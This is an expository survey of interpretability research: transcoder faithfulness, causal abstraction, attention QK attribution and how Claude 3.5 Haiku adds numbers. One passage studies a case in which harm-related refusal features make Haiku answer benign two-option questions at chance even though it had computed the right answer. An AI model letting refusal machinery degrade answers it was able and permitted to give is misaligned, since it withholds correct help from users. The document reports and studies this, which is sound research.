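The fixed strength was too high for many pairs, which may explain part of the gap. Birardi and Paulo also left attention free to change, unlike the researchers who worked on Haiku, so their interventions could have effects that no attribution graph predicts. The results for cities are harder to explain. Swapping only the city features worked for 8 per cent of pairs. Swapping the state and capital features worked for 44 per cent, but swapping the city features as well lowered this to 32 per cent. If the model works from city to state to capital, changing the city should be a good way to change the state and capital too. Birardi and Paulo suggest that city features encode what the model reads and not what it should produce, but this mostly restates the pattern.

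## Copenhagen and Denmark, one prompt with two causal graphs

Lindsey and colleagues built the Dallas graph with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Other substitutes for the MLP layers may produce a graph with different causes for the same prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which their 18-layer research model completes with "Denmark". They drew one graph with a CLT and another with ordinary transcoders, one per MLP layer.

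The per-layer graph contains a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features at the first layer replace the path, and the mutual strengthening does not appear. The average path from an input token to the output has 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the CLT graph.

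Ameisen and colleagues don't settle whether the exchange also happens in the underlying model. If it does, the CLT graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the model computes. They call this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which interventions have the same effects in the substitute model as in the underlying model.

### What merging gains and loses

A chain of seven features for one city adds little to an explanation if each feature only keeps the information strong enough to read. The chain also breaks if any of the seven features is missing from its transcoder. If each transcoder has a 90 per cent chance of containing the feature it needs, the probability that the whole chain is intact is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. A CLT can replace the chain with a single feature.

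The problem arises when the model computes something new between the repetitions. For example, a three-layer model might work as follows on prompts about Copenhagen. Layer 1 writes one unit of Copenhagen to the residual stream. Layer 2 reads Copenhagen and writes one unit of Denmark. Layer 3 reads Denmark and writes another unit of Copenhagen. Per-layer transcoders need three features to describe this. A CLT can describe it with one feature, which detects Copenhagen at layer 1 and writes Copenhagen at layer 1, Denmark at layer 2 and Copenhagen again at layer 3.

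Both substitutes reproduce every MLP output exactly, but they behave differently if we delete Denmark from the stream between layers 2 and 3. The original model and the per-layer transcoders then end up with one unit of Copenhagen, because there is no Denmark for layer 3 to read. The CLT still ends up with two, because its single feature reads only at layer 1. Its graph shows Copenhagen as the cause of everything, with no effect from Denmark.

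### Why training may favour skipped steps

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, argue that CLT training actively encourages such shortcuts. To have a case where they knew the right answer, they set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

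e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for c, d, g and h. The second layer has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The per-layer transcoders also reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. In the network itself, cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the answer.

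The reason is that each active feature in a CLT adds to the training penalty, but an already active feature adds little more by writing to extra layers. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3, whereas the lengths for nine separate features, each writing one of those vectors, add up to 9. The tanh in Anthropic's penalty widens the gap because it caps the penalty for any one feature.

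We have no known right answer to check against in language models, so the evidence there is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the per-layer transcoders the number was similar throughout. They also computed graphs for several dozen prompts with existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs all layers contributed about equally. Their theory predicts this, but a CLT that merged only genuine repetitions would also shift features towards the early layers, so these measurements don't distinguish harmless merging from harmful merging.

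The shift may also depend on the model and the training recipe. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B that could distribute 360 active features per token freely across the layers. The third layer averaged 13.8 of them, although its output is easy to reconstruct, and Zhuo and colleagues consider this consistent with the argument about extra outputs. But the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the middle of the model, where reconstruction is hardest.

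A closer look at one prompt gives better evidence. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT licence, a standard software licence, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, Lange and colleagues found one group of features that promotes any form of the word "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them negatively made Gemma predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up. They could not find a counterpart to the verb-list features in the CLT. The CLT graph suggests that Gemma memorised the text, whereas the per-layer graph suggests that much of the prediction comes from general grammar, with memory adding a correction.

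The steering results show that later computation in Gemma responds to the verb-list direction, but not that Gemma normally relies on that direction for this prompt. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right about the prompt and the per-layer transcoders wrong.

In a comment under the online version of the argument, one reader objected that the licence example might only mean that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that they expect the penalty to make such omissions systematic, and that they were working on more cases. Another reader had already tried the remedy that Lange and colleagues consider most promising, penalising the length of the output at each layer separately and adding up the results. In CLTs for Qwen 3, this hardly changed how the active features were spread over the layers. The reader apparently kept the tanh, which still capped the penalty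 for any one feature, and this may be why the change had so little effect.

### Per-layer transcoders can invent steps too

Per-layer transcoders have fewer ways to go wrong because each one starts from the model's real activations and imitates only one layer. But *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that even a transcoder for a single layer can learn a mechanism that the layer doesn't have.

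Olah's layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learns exactly these two features for each position. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that activates on this list and outputs its absolute values. The layer has no such feature, but the transcoder learns it because it can then handle a frequent input with fewer active features. The effect grew with both the amount of repetition and the pressure to keep features inactive.

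The real layer and the transcoder give the same outputs on the repeated list, but they respond differently when we change one number slightly. Changing the first number affects only the first output in the real layer, but it affects all three in the transcoder, because all three inputs activate the shared feature. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each input. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, the invented feature disappeared, though some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate.

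He does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because overlapping features leave traces in the Jacobian that do not need explaining. He also describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

### How closely the substitutes match the original

Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness more broadly in their 18-layer model. In their least demanding test, described in the previous section, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on about half of the selected prompts. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easier to predict. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. But two models can give the same answer through different computations, as the hand-built network shows.

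To test the routes, the researchers ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how strongly each later feature in the original model changed. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence calculated from the graphs was 0.72. This measure compares rankings, so it is 1 if pairs of features with more influence always have larger ablation effects, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The graphs are a fairly good guide to which features most affect which others. However, the test ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and the way the researchers intervene nearly guarantees the direct effects, which probably raises the correlation.

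A more general test compares the full change in activations. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance at one token position in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention patterns fixed in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations and compared the resulting changes. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these figures are consistent with the replacement model predicting a change of about the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction.

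The agreement between predicted and real changes gets worse from layer to layer. The predicted direction stays related to the real one for a while, but the predicted size can end up completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the divisors of layer normalisation fixed, so nothing in it limits a growing change. The graph is therefore less reliable for longer causal paths.

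Per-layer transcoders reached about the same cosine similarity as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but with the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster after that. If CLTs skipped steps everywhere, we might expect them to do clearly worse on this test, and they didn't. But an average over many changes could easily hide the loss of a few important steps.

Two further scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of unexplained error. Completeness, also used for the Dallas graph, is calculated one step at a time, while the replacement score is calculated over whole paths. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the input tokens rather than from error nodes. If every node in a chain gets 10 per cent of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score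 is 0.9² = 0.81 for two steps and 0.9⁷ = 0.48 for seven.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Substitute | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two are almost equally complete at each step, so most of the gap in the replacement score probably comes from path length. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length in the Copenhagen graphs gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. Both are close to the reported scores, though the path lengths come from a different prompt.

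A high replacement score therefore doesn't prove that a CLT is faithful, since a CLT can raise its score by skipping steps. The CLT for the hand-built network made no errors, so it would score 1 on both measures. The number of active features also affects the replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on 100 prompts, and their own method came first with a replacement score of 0.62 and a completeness of 0.90. The CLT with the worst reconstruction came second on the replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features.

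### Whether a network has one correct explanation

One reader of the argument about CLTs cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other.

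Even for a single network, though, several explanations may pass every test. The usual framework for such tests is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, such as one that looks up a city's state and then the state's capital. The researcher then maps each variable of the algorithm to part of the network, for example the state to a set of directions at layer 15. If the mapping is correct, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

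The test is called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on the Oakland prompt and records the activity in the part assigned to the state. The researcher then runs the network on the Dallas prompt, replacing that part's activity with the recorded activity. In the algorithm, replacing Texas with California changes the capital to Sacramento, so the network should answer "Sacramento". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. The Texas and California swap in Haiku was a looser version of this test, because the researchers could choose how strongly to change the features.

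In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) applied such criteria to networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of it.

Some of these alternatives are harmless. In the hand-built network, we can say that the first layer checks whether each pair differs and the second checks whether both do. We can also say that the first layer checks whether each pair is equal and the second checks whether neither is. These descriptions state the same logic, and both pass every interchange intervention. Redundancy is a bigger problem. If Dallas and Texas can each produce Austin alone, a circuit without Texas and a circuit without the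 direct link from Dallas to Austin both reproduce the answer, but we would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether the model needs the intermediate concept.

Researchers usually require the map to be linear, so that a variable corresponds to a set of directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows the problem with omitting the restriction by proving that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can then map almost any algorithm onto any network.

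For example, in the fork from the first section, the model never uses Texas to reach Austin. A sufficiently complicated map can read the city from the activations and look up its state in a table of its own. To replace Texas with California, it swaps the activations for others that make the network answer "Sacramento". Every interchange intervention gives the predicted result, but the knowledge about states is in the map, not the network. Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect accuracy even with language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task.

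One response is to keep the map linear. Sutter and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the assumption that models store information linearly. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, similarly connect what a network computes with prediction and generalisation. Testing a map on cities not used to construct it would expose one that had memorised a list, but a map that had itself learned geography would still pass.

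This objection applies less to transcoders, because nobody specifies in advance which algorithm they should find, and their features are simple directions with thresholds. It still applies in part, because a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders can both match a model's activations but imply different steps. Researchers have seen similar discrepancies with other methods. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a CLT analysis of how GPT-2 compares two numbers, which found interesting structure but also some differences from the mechanism an earlier team had found.

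An experiment could test the two graphs against each other, at least in the Copenhagen case. Only the per-layer graph predicts that removing the representation of Denmark from the original model's middle layers would weaken the later Copenhagen features.

### Graphs learned from which features occur together

Attribution graphs get their edges from the weights of a substitute model. It would be much cheaper to record which features are active on many prompts and infer the edges statistically. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried this with GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. They used 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks, averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over all the tokens of a question, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on the results. For each benchmark they then took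 the 64 features that were active most often and looked for a matrix W that minimises

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

C has a row for each question and a column for each feature. The first term rewards predicting every feature from the others, and the second keeps the number of edges low. The third term penalizes cycles, since h(W) is zero only if the graph has none. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 edges.

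Meherab and colleagues introduced the Causal Fidelity Score to evaluate the graphs. They picked 20 features with many outgoing edges and 20 random ones, and estimated how much ablating each feature would change the features it points to. The score is the average ratio of the effect of a feature with many edges to that of a random one, with each ratio capped at 10. A score of 1 corresponds to chance. The average over the three benchmarks and five random seeds was 5.65. Choosing features by how much their activity varies instead gave 3.38, by how active they are gave 2.48, and at random gave 1.03.

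These numbers are weak evidence about causes inside GPT-2, because Meherab and colleagues ablate features in the fitted equation rather than in GPT-2 itself. They set a feature to zero and calculate how the prediction CW changes. A feature with large entries in W must then have a large effect, whether or not those entries describe anything that happens in GPT-2.

Random features are also a very weak baseline. Many of them have no outgoing edges, so their effect is zero and the ratio usually hits the cap. If 52 per cent of the pairs scored 10 and all the others scored 1, the average would already be 5.7. Meherab and colleagues mention the problem and propose using only random features that have outgoing edges. They conclude that the true score would be even higher without the cap, but a better baseline could just as well lower it.

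A more basic reason to doubt the direction of the edges is that all the features come from layer 12, and activations in the same layer cannot affect one another during a single run. Two features may be active together because an earlier layer caused both, as in the fork. The ban on cycles forces the method to give each edge a direction but does not ensure that the direction is correct. At most, the graphs identify features that help to predict many others. Testing whether those features cause anything would require changing them in GPT-2 itself.

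### Predicting wrong steps from the shape of a graph

Even a graph that is wrong about some causes could be useful if its overall shape indicates when a model makes a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), using step-by-step solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced the model's MLP layers with per-layer transcoders and made an attribution graph for each step. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features remained after pruning, how these were distributed over the layers and how densely they were connected. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

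The classifier outperformed every alternative the researchers tried, all of which used either the model's output probabilities or its raw activations. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50 per cent is chance.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
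| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems in words) | 70.2 | 62.6 |

Even so, the errors would be hard to find in practice. If the classifier were set to catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37 per cent of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80 per cent in GSM8K.

The classifier's input also includes the probability of the model's chosen token and a measure of its uncertainty. These cannot explain the whole advantage, since methods based on them alone reached only about 60 per cent in arithmetic. But a graph can predict errors even if its edges are wrong. For example, difficult steps might activate more features, in which case a count of active features would help predict errors. Zhao and colleagues found that the signs of an error differ a lot between tasks, so the classifier has probably not learned a general pattern of faulty reasoning.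 They also report correcting some wrong steps by changing individual transcoder features. This is better evidence that those features contributed to the errors, because changing a feature that merely accompanied a mistake should not correct it.

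## What makes attention move information between words

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attended to one word and not another, which for some prompts is the most interesting part. One example from Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote their first letters, and these features activate a "say DAG" feature. "National" has minimal influence on the output.

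The prompt already contains the N, so the model doesn't need a letter from National. It still has to continue with Digital instead of starting the name again, and National could matter for that. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that National acts mainly by influencing attention patterns.

### The two halves of an attention head

The query-key (QK) half of a head determines how much one position attends to another, and the output-value (OV) half determines what the head copies. Let h(i) be the residual stream at the position that attends, and h(j) the stream at a position it can attend to. The QK half gives this pair of positions a score,

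s(i,j) = (W_Q h(i)) · (W_K h(j)) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights,

w(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,m))

where the sum runs over every position m that i can attend to. These weights set how much the OV half copies from each position. An attribution graph treats them as constants, so a feature that affects the output only by changing them has no edge in the graph, however important it is.

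### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The score is a product of the two streams, so if we write each stream as a sum of features, we can multiply out the product. Let

h(i) = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + r(i)

h(j) = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + r(j)

where the φ's are feature directions, the a's and c's are their strengths at the two positions, and r(i) and r(j) are whatever the features leave out. Then

s(i,j) = Σ aₘ cₙ M(m,n) + terms containing r(i) or r(j)

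M(m,n) = φₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K φₙ / √d

The sum runs over every pair of a query-side feature m, at the position that attends, and a key-side feature n, at the position being attended to. For a given head, M(m,n) is the fixed amount by which the pair raises or lowers the score when both features have strength 1. Splitting the score this way is called QK attribution.

This example uses invented features and numbers to show how National could matter in the acronym prompt. Suppose a head at "(N" can attend only to Digital and Analytics. The table shows its score for Digital.

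| Feature at "(N" | Feature at "Digital" | Strengths | M | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue after N | follows an N-word | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| continue after N | capitalised word | 2 and 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| in an acronym | follows an N-word | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| in an acronym | capitalised word | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Digital's total score is 3.5. Analytics has the "capitalised word" feature at the same strength but does not follow a word starting with N, so its score is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Softmax gives Digital a weight of e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^0.5), or 95 per cent.

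If we remove National, Digital no longer follows a word starting with N. Digital's score falls to 0.5, and each word gets half the attention. The feature for Digital's first letter is as strong as before, but the head now copies only about half as much of it. A graph that holds the attention weight at 95 per cent would not show this effect.

The two "capitalised word" pairs add 0.5 to both scores, so they don't affect which word gets more attention. To explain why a head attended to one word, we therefore have to compare the contributions to that word's score with the contributions to the other words' scores.

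QK attribution needs a good list of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without one. Researchers choose a property and compare queries and keys that match on it with ones that don't. They average the products of query and key entries in each case, and the difference between the averages gives the directions that the attention head uses for the property.

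They tested this on small attention heads trained to find one of 16 items by two hidden properties. Swapping both properties between two items' keys moved all the attention from one item to the other, whereas swapping random directions had much less effect. The method doesn't separate the properties properly when they need more dimensions than the head has. It can also find only properties that a researcher thought to test.

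### Adding attention to attribution graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added QK attribution to the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first had to find which heads were responsible for a given edge. This is difficult when the edge's two features are several layers apart, because information can take many routes between them. If each layer has 20 heads, information can go through any head or stay in the residual stream, which makes 21 options per layer and about 4 million routes through five layers.

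Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. No edge can then pass through a chain of heads, so they can calculate each head's share of an edge. The disadvantage is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

One of their prompts works much like the invented example. It contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". In the attention heads that copy "Sue", a "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. Features for names of aunts and uncles on both sides contribute separately to the same attention score.

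In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of the most important heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads for this. They suspect that other heads made up for the ones they changed. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

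Their case studies don't include the acronym prompt, so the explanation for National remains a hypothesis.

### How Haiku chooses option B

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The earlier attribution graph had a direct edge from the B in the prompt to the B in the answer. This edge explains almost nothing about why Haiku chose B, since the model could have copied any of the three letters.

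QK attribution shows that the heads responsible attend to "correct answer" features on the key side. On the query side, they respond to a feature that *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". A constant term on the query side also interacts with the "correct answer" features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They do so more strongly when the model has to choose an option.

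To check this, Kamath and colleagues changed the "correct answer" features on the key side. They weakened them on the tokens for option B, and in further runs also strengthened them on the tokens for A or C. Haiku's answer changed while the text of the options stayed the same, which is good evidence that the features affect which letter the model copies.

There is only a partial explanation of how Haiku computes that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on "end of World War 2" features in the question. But error nodes obscure most of the information that reaches the 1945 option from other words.

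The mechanism also can't work when the options come before the question. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so no feature on an option can mark it as correct. A blog post, *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, compares the two orders in Llama 3 models and argues that a different mechanism must be involved. According to the post, "correct answer" features may still help in some cases, and a list of the heads with the largest direct effects could miss them. This small study of other models limits how far we can generalise from Haiku, but it doesn't contradict the result for this prompt.

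Luger and colleagues found that one of these heads has a broader role. None of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue, it also attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Different features were active in each case, but the head's key matrix maps the key-side features to similar directions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, though they looked at only a handful of examples.

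### A concept that the model computes but does not fetch

If a model computes an intermediate concept at one word and uses it at another, an attention head has to move it. For example, if Haiku computed Texas at the word "Dallas" but no head at a later position attended to that word, the answer could be wrong even though the Texas feature was active.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a failure of this kind. The researchers gave Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. Yet in 93 per cent of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.

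The heads that normally fetch the correct answer often attended to the wrong one. The researchers traced this to a query-side feature that is active when Haiku declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature interacts negatively with key-side features for harmful phrases. In one of the heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The query-side feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

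Suppressing the query-side feature in some middle-layer heads restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not work consistently, but strengthening it on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81 per cent. This pair of features seems to be only part of the mechanism, and Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. But suppressing the query-side feature changed only what the heads attended to, which supports the view that Haiku had represented the correct answer but did not retrieve it.

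An attention head can find a concept at a word that has nothing to do with that concept. Luger and colleagues studied a text about a trip to Zambia in which a head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", partly because the "a" carried a Zambian feature. An earlier head had written the feature there after attending back to the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The drop matches the head's behaviour elsewhere, where it attends between places that don't belong together.

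Attention can also make an intermediate concept unnecessary. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The query-key product itself seems to make the comparison. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

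### Simplifying attention

Even with QK attribution, dozens of heads may contribute to one edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models to attend to fewer words. In each head, they gave every pair of positions a gate that leaves the attention weight unchanged when open and sets it to exactly zero when closed. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a chosen limit.

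In GPT-2, only 0.22 per cent of attention links remained active, and prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, 0.44 per cent remained and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits also became smaller. In a copying task, it took 61 heads to account for 90 per cent of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter, but only 9 in the sparse version. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads to account for 90 per cent of an edge.

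For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80 per cent of the edges from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. The keys of these heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues say this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' findings on antonyms. In Haiku, however, the "opposite" features were on the query side, and inhibiting them there made the model predict synonyms of "small" in a French version of the task.

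The main difficulty with this approach is that retraining changes the model. The five heads show that a simple circuit can do the task, but the original GPT-2 may use a different one. Barez and colleagues also call the need to fine-tune a trained model the method's primary limitation.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train Lorsa, a substitute for a model's attention layers, and leave the model itself unchanged. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layers, but few are active at a time and each can write in only one direction. They report that some of Lorsa's heads are cleaner versions of known heads, such as those that copy repeated text. They also found that performance dropped significantly when they gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions, which suggests that where a head attends often depends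 on several properties at once. Luger and colleagues add that copying requires many output directions, so Lorsa has to split this behaviour across many heads.

OpenMOSS, a research group, has combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and the MLP layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can now generate graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B. In their example, a graph of the Dallas prompt, users can select an attention node to see which feature pairs made a head attend from one word to another. The announcement reports no interventions on these nodes, so we don't yet know whether Qwen itself retrieves Texas in the way the graph suggests.

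## How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers usually have to guess what a feature represents from the passages that activate it. Arithmetic removes most of the guesswork, because researchers can run all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and record which ones activate each feature.

Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gets sums like this right. Their main example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They included "calc" because their smaller 18-layer comparison model does much better with it.

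### Three kinds of feature

An operand plot is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one for each addition problem. A cell's position gives the two numbers being added, the operands, and its shade shows how active a feature is at the "=" sign. The pattern's shape indicates what the feature responds to.

| Kind of feature | Example | Responds to | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | "add a number ending in 9" | one operand | stripes parallel to an axis |
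| Lookup table | "_6 + _9" | a property of each operand | separate points or patches |
| Sum | "the sum ends in 5" | the total | diagonal lines |

The underscore stands for any digit, so the "_6 + _9" feature is active for both 36+59 and 16+29. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled this feature from ordinary text and mistook it for a feature for any sum ending in 5, because the next number in those passages tended to end in 5. The operand plot shows the difference, since a feature for any sum ending in 5 would also be active for 7+8.

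### The paths to 95

One path in the attribution graph computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 activates the "_6 + _9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. In one of them, "add something near 57" activates "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates "the sum is near 92". The model then combines the estimate with the last digit, 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the sum must be 95.

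The size paths in this graph estimate the whole sum at once, so their estimate already includes the 1 that a person adding on paper would carry from the ones to the tens. No step in the graph carries it separately.

### Why one step is not enough

We might expect the model to manage without lookup table features. A feature for "the sum is 5" could simply read both operands and activate whenever they add up to 5. Ameisen and colleagues prove that this is impossible. A feature's input, before its threshold, is a sum of contributions, so for operands a and b it is

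f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where u(a) comes from the first operand, v(b) from the second, and c from everything else. Therefore

f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)

because both sides equal u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too. The feature is then also active for 1+3 or 2+4, which add up to 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

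A lookup table feature avoids the constraint by responding to only one combination of digits. Suppose that a final 6 in the first operand and a final 9 in the second each contribute 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active only if both digits are present. A sum feature in a later layer can take input from many lookup table features and become active if any one of them is active. Ten combinations of last digits give a sum ending in 5, including 6+9, 7+8 and 0+5.

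The constraint also applies to the lookup table features. Lindsey and colleagues describe "_6 + _9" as responding to the two digits in either order. If all its input came directly from the individual digits, it would also have to be active for 6+6 or 9+9. So either it is active for at least one of those sums, or it gets some of its input from earlier features that have already combined the operands.

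The proof assumes that attention patterns and layer normalisation divisors are the same for all four sums, which is only roughly true in a real model.

### Suppressing one digit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their original strength. When they did this to the feature for the final 6 of 36, the whole last-digit path weakened but the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98.

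The first digit is still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if Haiku had added the 9 to itself. But suppressing the final 9 made Haiku answer 91, not the 92 we would expect if it had added the 6 to itself. We can conclude that the last digit and the size of the sum depend on largely separate features, but we don't know where the wrong digit comes from.

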